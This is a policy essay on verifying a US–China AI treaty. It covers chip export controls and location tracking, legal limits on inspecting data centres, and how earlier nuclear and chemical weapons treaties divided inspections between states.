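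Transformer argued in 2026 that as long as China relies on American chips to train advanced models, the United States has the power to slow it down. That is probably true for a few years, but the embargo also guarantees Chinese companies a market for worse chips and makes smuggling profitable. CSIS judges that export controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts to become self-sufficient. A US government that wanted to verify a treaty in 2030 might therefore prefer to sell China monitored chips now, even if that reduced its lead. A government that wanted to stay as far ahead as possible would refuse to sell them, so Washington can't fully pursue both goals.

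China can also withhold supplies. By May 2025 it had retaliated against American controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which forced some electric car makers to stop production, according to The Cairo Review. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that Washington's focus on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure emphasises American strengths and hides areas where China is strong, including raw materials and components. If the United States threatened to cut off chips over a suspicious data centre, it would have to consider similar retaliation, and its evidence might be no better than a gap of 100,000 in an uncertain estimate.

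### The summons over the H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had a backdoor. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on selling the H20 to China.

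The charge against the H20 remains unproven, but Beijing had some reason to worry about later chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported high-end AI chips to support checks on their location. The bill did not require a remote off switch and left more intrusive functions to a later study. Supporters of a treaty have gone further. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and four include a kill switch, which would give Chinese officials reason to ask who would control it.

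Location checks could make the import side of State B's account much more accurate, since they would show where a chip was long after its sale. They would also be cheap. CSIS estimates that the servers that time the chips' replies would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But a chip that doesn't reply may just be switched off or in a data centre with no internet connection, and a state that controls its own network could delay or fake the signals.

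IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, written to help Washington enforce its export controls, suggests that the same checks could later monitor an international AI agreement. Beijing would then have to accept as a treaty safeguard a technology that its rival first built to keep chips out of China. It might doubt any assurances it received, because the company that made the chip would still be subject to American law. Chinese companies face the same suspicion abroad, partly because China's intelligence laws oblige them to help the state.

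The complaint was also convenient for Beijing. CSIS notes that Beijing has used export controls to justify heavy investment in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads, and warns that it would portray even limited tracking as American overreach. If security were the only concern, Chinese engineers could ask to examine the chip's design and firmware, and Nvidia might agree in order to keep the market. No examination would satisfy the regulator if the aim were to protect Huawei, so Beijing's response to such an offer would show more about its motives than the summons did.

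A more serious objection is that the sellers' records favour one side. The companies that could tell Washington how many chips China has bought are American or based in countries that depend on American protection. Beijing has no comparable friendly suppliers to tell it what Microsoft or Google has installed. It can read their published accounts and the American press, but if its estimate of State A's 10 million chips were also off by 5 per cent, the error would be 500,000 chips, enough for 25 covert clusters. Beijing could reasonably refuse to let foreign sellers' records be used as evidence against it unless it could examine the same records for American buyers. Nvidia and TSMC would then have to show Chinese auditors order books that their customers' competitors have never seen.

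## How courts, privacy law and trade secrets shape inspection in democracies

An American chip company could go to court to avoid showing its order books to Chinese auditors, but once Congress had turned the treaty into law, American courts would also enforce it against the company. The rule of law therefore gives companies in an open society ways to resist inspectors but also makes them less likely to hide a violation.

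### Whether only one side would obey

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to an AI treaty partly because they think the United States would comply with it. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that the American legal system backs treaties, so the rules "will be obeyed, more or less, in the United States", while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody followed them in China. They think Beijing knows this and favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from rules that slowed everybody else down. They want Washington to deny China those models and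 chips without negotiating.

The argument is plausible for private companies. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* in the Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, reaches individuals. It does so through a 1998 Act of Congress that makes it unlawful to knowingly develop, produce or acquire a chemical weapon. Under a similar statute for AI, a company that hid a training run could be prosecuted in courts the government does not control.

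The argument that democratic institutions prevent cheating is weaker for governments. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty as an example of what they expect from China, but Weimar Germany was a democracy. Governments can also avoid a treaty's limits without cheating, by refusing to join or by withdrawing. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, lists several American examples. The United States had "unsigned" the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, abandoned the Kyoto climate agreement and opted out of the World Court. In 1999 the Senate voted against ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. If China opened its data centres to inspectors and a new American president then withdrew from the treaty, American courts would offer China little protection. Dodge and Hochberg claim only that American institutions prevented cheating "while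 agreements were in effect".

A treaty also does little to bind companies until the legislature passes a law to implement it. The chemical weapons treaty came into force in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing Act 18 months later. The government was still only proposing its rules on samples and inspections in July 1999, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). India was slower. Its parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* in August of that year, but most of the Act took effect only in July 2005. In a delay as long as the 18 months Congress took, a covert cluster of 20,000 chips could finish three runs above the illustrative threshold.

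American rules on AI have been short-lived so far. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report plans for training runs at 10^26 operations, the same figure as the illustrative threshold. Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's export control on chips, two days before it was due to take effect. An AI treaty that rested on an executive order could lose its domestic force just as quickly, so China would have good reason to insist on a statute.

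Dodge and Hochberg's own article gives evidence that people can get around American rules while they are in force. It describes restricted chips that allegedly reached other buyers through Singapore under false paperwork, and Chinese customers who kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had barred the region. (According to the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote this part.) These cases involve foreign buyers as well as American sellers, but they suggest that "more or less" could cover a lot of violations.

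The harm from one-sided compliance also depends on what the treaty requires. Under a cap on training, a side that obeyed alone would fall behind in AI. The reference case has no cap, so a United States that declared everything while China hid a few runs would mainly lose information. That loss could still be serious, but it is much smaller than the one Dodge and Hochberg have in mind.

### When inspectors need a warrant

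The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) that this protection covers commercial buildings as well as homes. Officials therefore usually need a warrant to inspect a business without its consent. For a criminal search, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime in that particular place. For a routine regulatory inspection, they can get an administrative warrant by showing that they chose the site under a reasonable general plan, even if they do not suspect a violation.

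US courts allow warrantless inspections of "closely regulated" industries, whose owners should expect inspectors. The Supreme Court applied this exception to a junkyard in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a classification that LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*, a teaching text, calls somewhat implausible. Courts have since drawn the line in odd places. According to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*, the Court decided that the exception covers only a few industries and that hotels are not among them. But in *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), a federal appeals court applied it to California's massage businesses.

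Data centres have no comparable history of government inspection. Courts also consider how extensive the regulation is, whether other places regulate the industry in the same way, and how much of a threat the industry poses, according to a case summary on animallaw.info. A federal licensing system for large clusters would help the government show extensive regulation, and fear of dangerous AI might help it show a threat. But the government would still have to win the first case. As recently as 2024, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked a lower court to decide whether a Kansas licensee who had to admit inspectors within 30 minutes was in a closely regulated business.

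Cloud companies would probably fight the classification. Google, which rents out computing power, filed a brief in the hotel case arguing that the exception did not apply and that a judge should generally review such searches in advance. Even if the government won on classification, a court could still block the inspections. *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against warrantless searches, reports that a court blocked New York's cannabis inspections because the rules left officers too much discretion. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit any data centre at any time could fail for the same reason, but one that chose sites by a published formula would be easier to defend.

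Continuous checks raise a further problem. In its *Thompson v Wilson* brief against a rule requiring GPS trackers on lobster boats, the Liberty Justice Center calls constant tracking more invasive than the general search warrants that British officials used in colonial America. Opponents of location checks on AI chips could make the same argument, but it would be weaker because a boat's movements reveal what its captain does all day, while a chip installed in a rack should report the same place every time.

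### Customers' data on a cloud provider's machines

A cloud provider rents its machines to other companies, so an inspection of its data centre could expose the secrets of customers who do not know about it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors check chip identifiers and activity logs and confirm that the chips run only licensed code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds security cameras and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. The provider owns the building, the chips and the cameras and keeps some of the logs, but the code belongs to its customers.

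Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in a Harvard law journal, that the Fourth Amendment would protect a cloud customer's data more strongly than records of how much computing power the customer bought. Courts have long held that people give up much of their protection for information they hand to a company in the ordinary course of business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Records of computing purchases would probably count as such information, so the government could collect them without a warrant. The customer's own data would probably stay protected, especially if encrypted. No court has decided the question for cloud computing, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting something does not by itself create a right to privacy in it.

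The unprotected records would give inspectors part of what they need. At the speed assumed earlier, the illustrative threshold amounts to about 2.9 million chip-days, or 50,000 H100s for 58 days. A provider could list every customer who bought more than that in a year. But if a customer bought a million chip-days from each of three providers, no provider would list it, and the government would have to add up the providers' records itself.

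The list would also contain many innocent customers. A company that used 10,000 H100s for a year to answer users' questions would buy 3.65 million chip-days without training anything. Suppose that 40 customers exceed the threshold and one of them has hidden a training run. Based on the purchase records alone, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of being the violator, which a judge would be unlikely to accept as probable cause. To clear the other 39, inspectors would need to know what each customer used its chips for, which is the information most likely to require a warrant.

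A cloud provider may not know what its customers are computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted or isolated even while the chip is processing it, so the provider's staff cannot read it. A government that wanted to see the data would have to make the provider build a way in. Lu argues that this would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because code is expression and the state would be forcing the company to write it. The closest test came in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help it open a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that the FBI paid somebody else to break into the phone before the district court heard the dispute, which left the question open.

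The wording of a reporting duty could determine whether a company needs warrants to comply. Courts have accepted that internet companies may search their own services for images of child abuse and must report what they find. But if a law forced a cloud provider to search its customers' files for signs of undeclared training, Lu thinks a court could treat the provider as an agent of the government, and its searches would then need warrants too. A duty to report chip-days, which the company already tracks for billing, avoids this problem.

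Regulators may still ask for more than they need. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, observed that after companies such as Uber and Airbnb entered regulated markets, they were giving governments more data on individuals than ever, and that the law on regulatory searches seemed at first glance to allow it. If Congress licensed data centres to make inspections easier, the government could similarly end up with more data on people who rent computing power.

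Trade secrets are a separate worry because they lose their value when a competitor learns them. A court can award a company damages for a stolen secret, but it cannot make the competitor forget it, and international inspectors often have immunity from lawsuits. Bernabei and colleagues want on-chip mechanisms to collect only limited information, such as whether a run crossed a threshold or snapshots of a model's weights, the internal numbers it acquires in training. Whether a run crossed a threshold would reveal little, but the weights are close to the whole product, and a leading laboratory would probably rather show an inspector its training data. A treaty could have a machine check the snapshot without showing it to anyone, but the laboratory would have to trust the machine.

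EU data-protection law also protects the people whom data describe, even if they have no dealings with the cloud provider. A company needs a legal ground for processing information about identifiable people and faces extra restrictions on sending it out of the Union. A count of chips contains no such information, but the American reporting rule proposed in 2024, which never took effect, would have been more problematic in Europe because it asked for customers' names, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Training data can be even more sensitive, because they may include medical or financial records. A foreign inspector who copied part of a training set in Frankfurt and took it home could be exporting thousands of people's records.

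An implementing law could provide the legal basis for such reports, but people could still challenge in court whether inspectors needed every item. The EU's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the illustrative threshold. But American and European governments have often disagreed over data sharing and privacy, so EU courts might reject a reporting form that American courts had accepted.

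### The American chemical weapons law

Congress has already written one law that lets international inspectors into private American factories. The chapter implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the government to first seek the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant once the government swears to a list of facts, including that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectorate selected it by the agreed procedure. The owner normally takes no part in the hearing. For the less dangerous categories of chemical, the government must also show that the visit will not take the country past 20 routine inspections in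 the year.

Challenge inspections are much harder to get. If the owner refuses one, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and it must give the judge the accusing state's evidence. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law. However, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if he decides that the inspection may threaten national security.

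Other clauses protect the companies. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not look at pricing, research, patent or personnel data. No sample may leave the United States for analysis. An FBI agent goes with every team, but the U.S. Code bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from going along. This should reassure owners that a chemical weapons inspection will not lead to fines for unrelated violations.

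| Provision for chemical plants | Likely effect if an AI law copied it |
|---|---|
| Owner may refuse consent | A cloud provider could make the government see a judge first |
| Administrative warrant for routine visits | Declared data centres would open after a short delay |
| Criminal warrant for challenge inspections | A foreign accusation would have to convince an American judge |
| Samples stay in the country | Inspectors would study logs and code on American soil |
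| President may deny an inspection | Classified clusters could stay closed |

Routine inspections would probably work. A company could delay inspectors for a few days, but it could hardly move 50,000 chips in that time. It could delete its logs in an afternoon, so the treaty would need a rule that the company keep them, or a copy that the company could not alter. A cap on visits could weaken inspections more than warrant requirements would. If an AI law limited routine inspections to 20 a year, inspectors would take ten years to visit each of State A's 200 declared sites once.

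Legal limits on inspection would matter most for hidden clusters. Suppose that China's intelligence services learned from an employee about an undeclared American training run. To get an inspection, Beijing would have to give Washington enough evidence to persuade a judge, and that evidence might identify the employee. The American government would also be requesting a warrant in a case where it was itself under suspicion. If the administration was hiding the run, it could present the case badly or use the president's power to refuse the inspection. State B's leadership could also refuse, without needing a statute.

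Even at a declared site, a cloud provider's consent to inspection might not cover its customers' code. The chemical weapons law lets inspectors see on-site records and files that bear on compliance, and the operator can consent to that. But a federal appeals court has held that an email company's right to look at its customers' messages did not eliminate the customers' own privacy rights. By analogy, a provider could admit inspectors and show them its billing records, while a customer could still object to anyone reading its code.

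The ban on exporting samples has caused real trouble for chemical inspections, and Chayes calls it a major problem. Sending a sample to a laboratory that the inspected state does not control helps stop that state from tampering with the result. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a saved portion of a training run that inspectors recompute to check whether the declared code and data produce the same result. Inspectors would then see the code, and anyone who copied it could use it, whereas a vial of an industrial chemical usually reveals much less. The case for keeping samples at home is therefore stronger for AI than it was for chemicals, provided that inspectors could bring or choose the computers.

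Some of these limits came from the Senate. Chayes reports that Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions before ratification, including the right to refuse challenge inspections on national security grounds and the ban on exporting samples. The treaty allowed no reservations, but she thinks the conditions amounted to them. A president who refused an inspection on those grounds could therefore obey American law while violating the treaty. By 2006 no president had done so. The power to refuse still seriously weakens the claim that American institutions rule out cheating, because Congress wrote the loophole into law.

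### The inspections that Washington rejected in 2001

American companies and officials can also block inspections before they become law. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had violated through Biopreparat. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the talks.

Chayes attributes the American position to the risk to trade secrets and, in some instances, to national security. Pharmaceutical companies lobbied against the protocol because they feared that inspectors would expose their secrets. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked on controlling biological weapons, told Chayes that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. The protocol would have exempted research facilities, and by the time a company is producing a drug, the drug already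 has commercial protection.

Meselson's answer would not reassure an AI company, because AI laboratories rely on secrecy, while drug companies publish their inventions in patents. The sensitive work in AI happens during the large training runs that a treaty would cover, so exempting research facilities would exempt much of what inspectors came to check. American officials could therefore repeat their objections of 2001 on stronger grounds, although a treaty that checked only the size of a training run would expose far less than one that checked its code.

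Industry does not always object to inspection. Chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave technical advice, even though it opened their own plants to inspectors. Bernabei and colleagues noted in 2024 that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead the creation of an international agency to verify compute. Washington has since turned against global regulation, and endorsing an agency is easier than admitting Chinese inspectors. Still, the chemical industry's example suggests that companies will accept inspections if they help write the rules.

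### Did other countries copy the exemptions?

Two years after the American Act, India gave its government the power to deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. The U.S. Code lets the president deny an inspection of any facility, but only on national security grounds. The similarity and the timing suggest that India copied the American exemption, though its legislators could have had the idea on their own.

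Chayes claims more broadly that American obstruction in the treaty's early years set an example. American officials filed reports late and argued with inspectors over tagging and weighing munitions, and she says that Russia and South Korea "followed suit". Her evidence comes largely from an unpublished master's thesis and concerns behaviour towards inspectors, not the wording of any country's law. She adds that Russia and China also objected to intrusive verification on grounds of trade secrets and security, and that such claims did not always stand up to careful analysis. South Korea was a democracy, so by her account the American example influenced open states as well as closed ones.

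One side's right to refuse inspections would be more likely to be copied in an AI treaty because the treaty would have so few parties. If Congress gave the president such a right, Beijing would ask for the same right in the treaty, and it would be hard to justify refusing. A shared right to refuse would hurt the United States more than China, because Washington has fewer other ways to find out what happens inside Chinese data centres than Beijing has for American ones.

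The warrant rules are less dangerous to copy, because they let inspectors overcome a company's refusal. They also make the inspection of a democracy look worse than it is. Suppose the owners of 20 of State A's 200 sites refused consent. State B would hear of all 20 refusals in the first round of visits, and newspapers would report the lawsuits. State B's own companies might refuse nobody, because their government had told them not to. At declared sites, the law would therefore make verification in an open society more visible and more contested, but not much less thorough. It would make verification less intrusive at undeclared sites, where a foreign accusation has to meet the standard of a criminal case, and at any site the president chose to close. Beijing could learn very little about the American government's honesty from a company's refusal, but it could learn something from how quickly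 officials sought a warrant.

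## Who was inspected under earlier treaties

Even if no company or president refused an inspection, an AI treaty would need a rule for dividing visits between the two countries. Suppose inspectors in the reference case can make 100 visits a year to declared sites. State A has declared 200 sites with 10 million chips, and State B has declared 50 sites with 1.9 million chips.

| Rule | Visits to A | Visits to B | Yearly visits per site in A | Yearly visits per site in B |
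|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to declared sites | 80 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| In proportion to declared chips | 84 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Equal quotas | 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If inspections were allocated by the number of sites or chips, at least four-fifths of the inspectors would go to State A, the open state, although nobody had judged it less trustworthy. Under equal quotas, both states would host the same number of visits, but inspectors would reach each of State B's sites about once a year and each of State A's about once every four years. State A's companies could call allocation by sites or chips unfair, and State B's officials could say the same of equal quotas.

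The rules also give governments different reasons to adjust their declarations. If State B merged its 50 sites into ten larger ones, the site rule would cut its visits from 20 to about five, although its computing power had not changed. If it hid 400,000 chips and declared only 1.5 million, the chip rule would cut its visits from 16 to 13. Under equal quotas, neither change would reduce its visits.

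### Why inspectors went to Germany, Japan and Canada

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, the IAEA was spending about 46 per cent of its safeguards budget on Germany, Japan and Canada. Few observers thought any of the three was likely to cheat.

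The agency had not singled them out. Its standard agreement, which a committee open to all members negotiated in 1970 and 1971, ties inspection to the amount and type of nuclear material at each facility. For a plant that handles plutonium, the most routine inspection the agency may carry out in a year is

30 × √*L* person-days,

where *L* is the plutonium in kilograms, and the limit never falls below 450. A plant with 1,600 kilograms could therefore receive up to 1,200 person-days of inspection. The limit for a power reactor is 50. A facility with very little material, such as a typical small research reactor, gets one routine inspection a year.

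These are ceilings, and the agency negotiates the actual effort with each state. The agreement lists factors to consider, including how well the state keeps its own accounts, but these can only lower the effort below the ceiling. A government's hostility to its neighbours could not raise it. Germany and Japan ran large civilian nuclear industries, so the agency sent inspectors there under the formula.

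There was a reasonable argument for this. The agency aimed to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treated as enough for a bomb. In a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that ordinary accounting could reliably catch the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. It also warned that if inspectors relaxed their checks in such a country, they would struggle to restore those checks if a government that wanted weapons later took power.

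Iraq, meanwhile, had little declared material and a large secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. The 46 per cent figure dates from January 1995, so it describes the agency's spending a few years after the war. An earlier estimate by the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman put the three countries' share at 55 per cent. The agency had few inspectors to spare, as IAEA figures from the late 1980s put its available inspection effort at just under 200 person-years worldwide.

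Sending more of those inspectors to Iraq might not have exposed the programme. In practice they checked declared material at declared facilities, and the agency evaluated each facility separately. Some of the secret work took place close to sites they visited, but it didn't appear in the accounts they were checking. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, blamed a lack of access, information and support from member states, and the agency's own mindset, in *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*. In the AI example, inspectors could make all 100 visits to State B and still miss a cluster that it had left off its list.

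The inspectors' nationality also matters. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* reported that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, always with prior notice. One former inspector's account cannot show that they were lenient, but governments that distrusted Moscow would have had less reason to trust a clean report, even after many visits.

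### How industrial democracies narrowed the inspections

Some of the limits that helped Iraq came from open societies protecting their industries. Mueller (2003), writing in the journal of Germany's United Nations association, reports that when governments were negotiating safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency asked for unlimited access within plants, access well before nuclear material arrived, and an unlimited right to inspect on suspicion. It got none of these because Germany, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland feared the burden on their nuclear industries.

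Germany and Japan objected partly on commercial grounds. Their companies competed with American and British ones to sell nuclear technology, but the treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. A German plant would have to stop work for inspectors and risk exposing its methods, while its American competitor would not. Washington and London responded by offering to let the agency inspect their civilian plants, but not their military ones.

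The nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspections did more to answer the complaint of unequal treatment than to equalise the work of being inspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could choose whether to inspect in these states, and it reduced or dropped those inspections when it later needed to save money, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*. The agency was right to do this if the purpose of inspection was to stop new countries from getting the bomb, but German and Japanese companies lost part of what they had been promised.

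Western Europe also had its own inspectorate, run by the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. According to the London think tank ODI, critics immediately worried that this amounted to self-inspection and that other regions would copy it to avoid outside inspectors.

Lawyers still dispute how far the agreement itself limited the agency's inspections. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the text always gave the agency the right and duty to check for undeclared material. The drafters had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to what a state reported. On her account, the agency did not use this right for 20 years. Either way, its member states had shown little interest in wider searches. Some were cautious mostly because they wanted to protect trade secrets, and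 their caution benefited countries with a great deal to hide.

If leading American AI companies won similar limits, State A would presumably give up the same access in State B.

### Equal quotas for missiles and a ceiling for chemicals

Three treaties on nuclear missiles and bombers, signed between 1987 and 2010, gave Washington and Moscow the same yearly quota of inspections, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The quotas ranged from 10 to 28, depending on the treaty and the year. Inspectors visited only declared facilities, where they mostly counted and measured things. Each government relied on satellites and spies to find anything the other had hidden.

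The United States and the Soviet Union also monitored each other's missile factories on matching terms. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States kept 30 inspectors beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, and the Soviet Union did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could not enter the factories, but they watched the perimeter and examined any outgoing load big enough to hold a banned missile, sometimes with an X-ray scanner. Negotiators left this kind of monitoring out of the 2010 treaty, New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

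Equal inspection quotas suited the United States and the Soviet Union because their arsenals were of broadly similar size, and each visit covered about the same share of either one. In the AI example, State A has more than five times as many chips as State B, so equal quotas would cover very different shares of each country's computing. Gate monitoring would also be less informative for AI, because inspectors outside a data centre could count the chips going in and out but would not see a forbidden training run inside.

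The Chemical Weapons Convention also caps inspections. The American law described earlier limits routine inspections of the less dangerous categories of chemical plant to 20 a year. This protects countries with the largest industries, because a state with 1,000 plants would receive no more visits than one with 100. The same cap in an AI treaty would mean far fewer visits than equal quotas, but State B's sites would still be inspected, on average, four times as often as State A's.

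The chemical treaty also lets a government demand a challenge inspection, so accusations can influence who is inspected. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, must admit the team within 108 hours of its arrival, and can negotiate over what the team sees. The treaty body's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but this takes a three-quarters vote. Governments have not demanded formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power behind it, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, even though these rules seem to favour the accuser. Under a treaty between the United States and China, any suspected violator would itself be a great power.

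### Sending inspectors where the risk is

After Iraq, many experts wanted the IAEA to concentrate on countries that worried them. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's members confirmed that it should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency began to evaluate each country as a whole, using all the information it had. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

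An open country could gain by accepting broader access, because the agency could make fewer routine visits once it concluded that the country had no undeclared nuclear activity. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor, where the agency could cut inspections from four a year to one if it was sure that the country had no secret reprocessing plant.

The agency called its wider use of this approach the "state-level concept", and in 2010 it set out plans to extend it to every country. Russia objected in 2012, and some other governments shared its concerns. They feared that officials would judge states politically and subjectively, and they asked what information would count and whether the agency could proceed without its members' approval. Russia had backed the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement itself. Rockwood suspected that some critics were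 using the debate to weaken the agency's powers.

The worry about bias has some basis, however. Baker concludes that the agency identifies suspect sites mainly through tips that national intelligence services choose to share. Governments with good satellites and spies can therefore influence where inspectors look, and can withhold information about an ally. American analysts had suggested also considering a country's military growth, its role in regional tensions or even its human rights record. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the agency's statute forbids discrimination between members and that politics can distort subjective criteria. Some members of the board also feared that any tougher rule they approved for another country would later apply to them.

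In the AI example, such a judgement could change which state receives more visits. Suppose the treaty weighted each site by the chance that nobody would leak a violation there. With the earlier invented figures, that chance is 0.2 in State A and 1 in State B, so State A's 200 sites count as 40 and State B's 50 count as 50. A then receives 44 visits and B receives 56. But if the chance of a leak in State A is 0.3 instead of 0.8, its sites count as 140 and it receives 74 visits. Nobody can measure the chance of a leak well enough to settle which figure is right, and each government would have a reason to argue for the one that sent more inspectors to the other.

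The IAEA kept the approach and tried to answer the criticism. A document it prepared for its members (IAEA, 2014) has a section on consistency and non-discrimination. By June 2022 the agency had approved state-level plans for 133 countries with comprehensive agreements, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. It had cleared 70 of them of undeclared activity.

Even so, inspectors kept visiting the large democracies. In 2016 they made 25 "complementary access" visits in Iran and 24 in Japan, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. These are the short-notice visits that the Additional Protocol allows. Japan, unlike Iran, had been cleared, but it had a much larger nuclear industry. The counts leave out routine inspections and don't show how much inspectors saw on each visit.

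Where inspectors go also depends on access. The APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that they had to leave Iran after its nuclear facilities were bombed in June 2025. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that early in the Covid pandemic, the IAEA found its work easier in Canada and Japan, where it has regional offices. Those offices carried out 71 inspections between March and May 2020. A risk-based plan can assign most inspections to a closed state, but when that state becomes inaccessible, open states may be the only ones still inspected.

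### What the treaty data can show

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, gave about 60 arms control professionals and students two days to look for lessons for AI in its database of arms control agreements. One part of the database lists 99 ways of checking compliance, from treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Each entry lists who does the checking, how much access the inspectors get, and the purpose, such as confirming an initial declaration or investigating a challenge.

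Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that the number of parties to an agreement best predicted who inspected. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, international bodies did the inspecting in nearly half the cases. Those bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they ran only 21 per cent of all the arrangements. However, many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 61 cases reflect a small number of negotiations.

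In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provided for verification, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, scored highest at about 59, followed by New START at 57 and the 1987 missile treaty at 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The researchers attribute the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had the same incentive and ability to demand strong checks.

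The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has the fourth-highest score, complicates that explanation because inspectors checked Iran but none of the governments it negotiated with. Heavy pressure on a weaker state can also produce thorough verification. Such pressure is little help in the reference case, since neither the United States nor China could impose those terms on the other.

Agreements in the database can also be coded for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the right to challenge a finding. Across 128 agreements, authority and burden rise almost together, while the right to challenge increases less. Treaties with many members offer more consultation but weaker inspection powers, whereas two-party treaties combine stronger inspection powers with heavier obligations. A large AI treaty might therefore give a state more opportunities to complain but less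 ability to inspect other members' data centres than a two-party treaty would.

None of this coding shows which countries bear the burden. It records that a treaty provides for inspection, but not that Germany received hundreds of visits and Iraq a handful. It also counts an inspection right that nobody uses the same as one used every week. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild in the coding, but India called it discriminatory, refused to join and built its own bomb. The data cover treaties that governments agreed on, so they contain little about the terms that made other negotiations fail.

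### Which rule an AI treaty would inherit

A treaty between the United States and China alone would probably use equal quotas, with each government inspecting the other, as Washington and Moscow did. The data suggest that two-party treaties almost never use an international body for inspections. Equal quotas would also be the easiest compromise. Beijing could argue for visits in proportion to chips, which would send 84 of every 100 to State A, while Washington could argue for more visits to State B because it is the more closed of the two. An equal split would let both leaders tell critics at home that the other side accepted the same terms.

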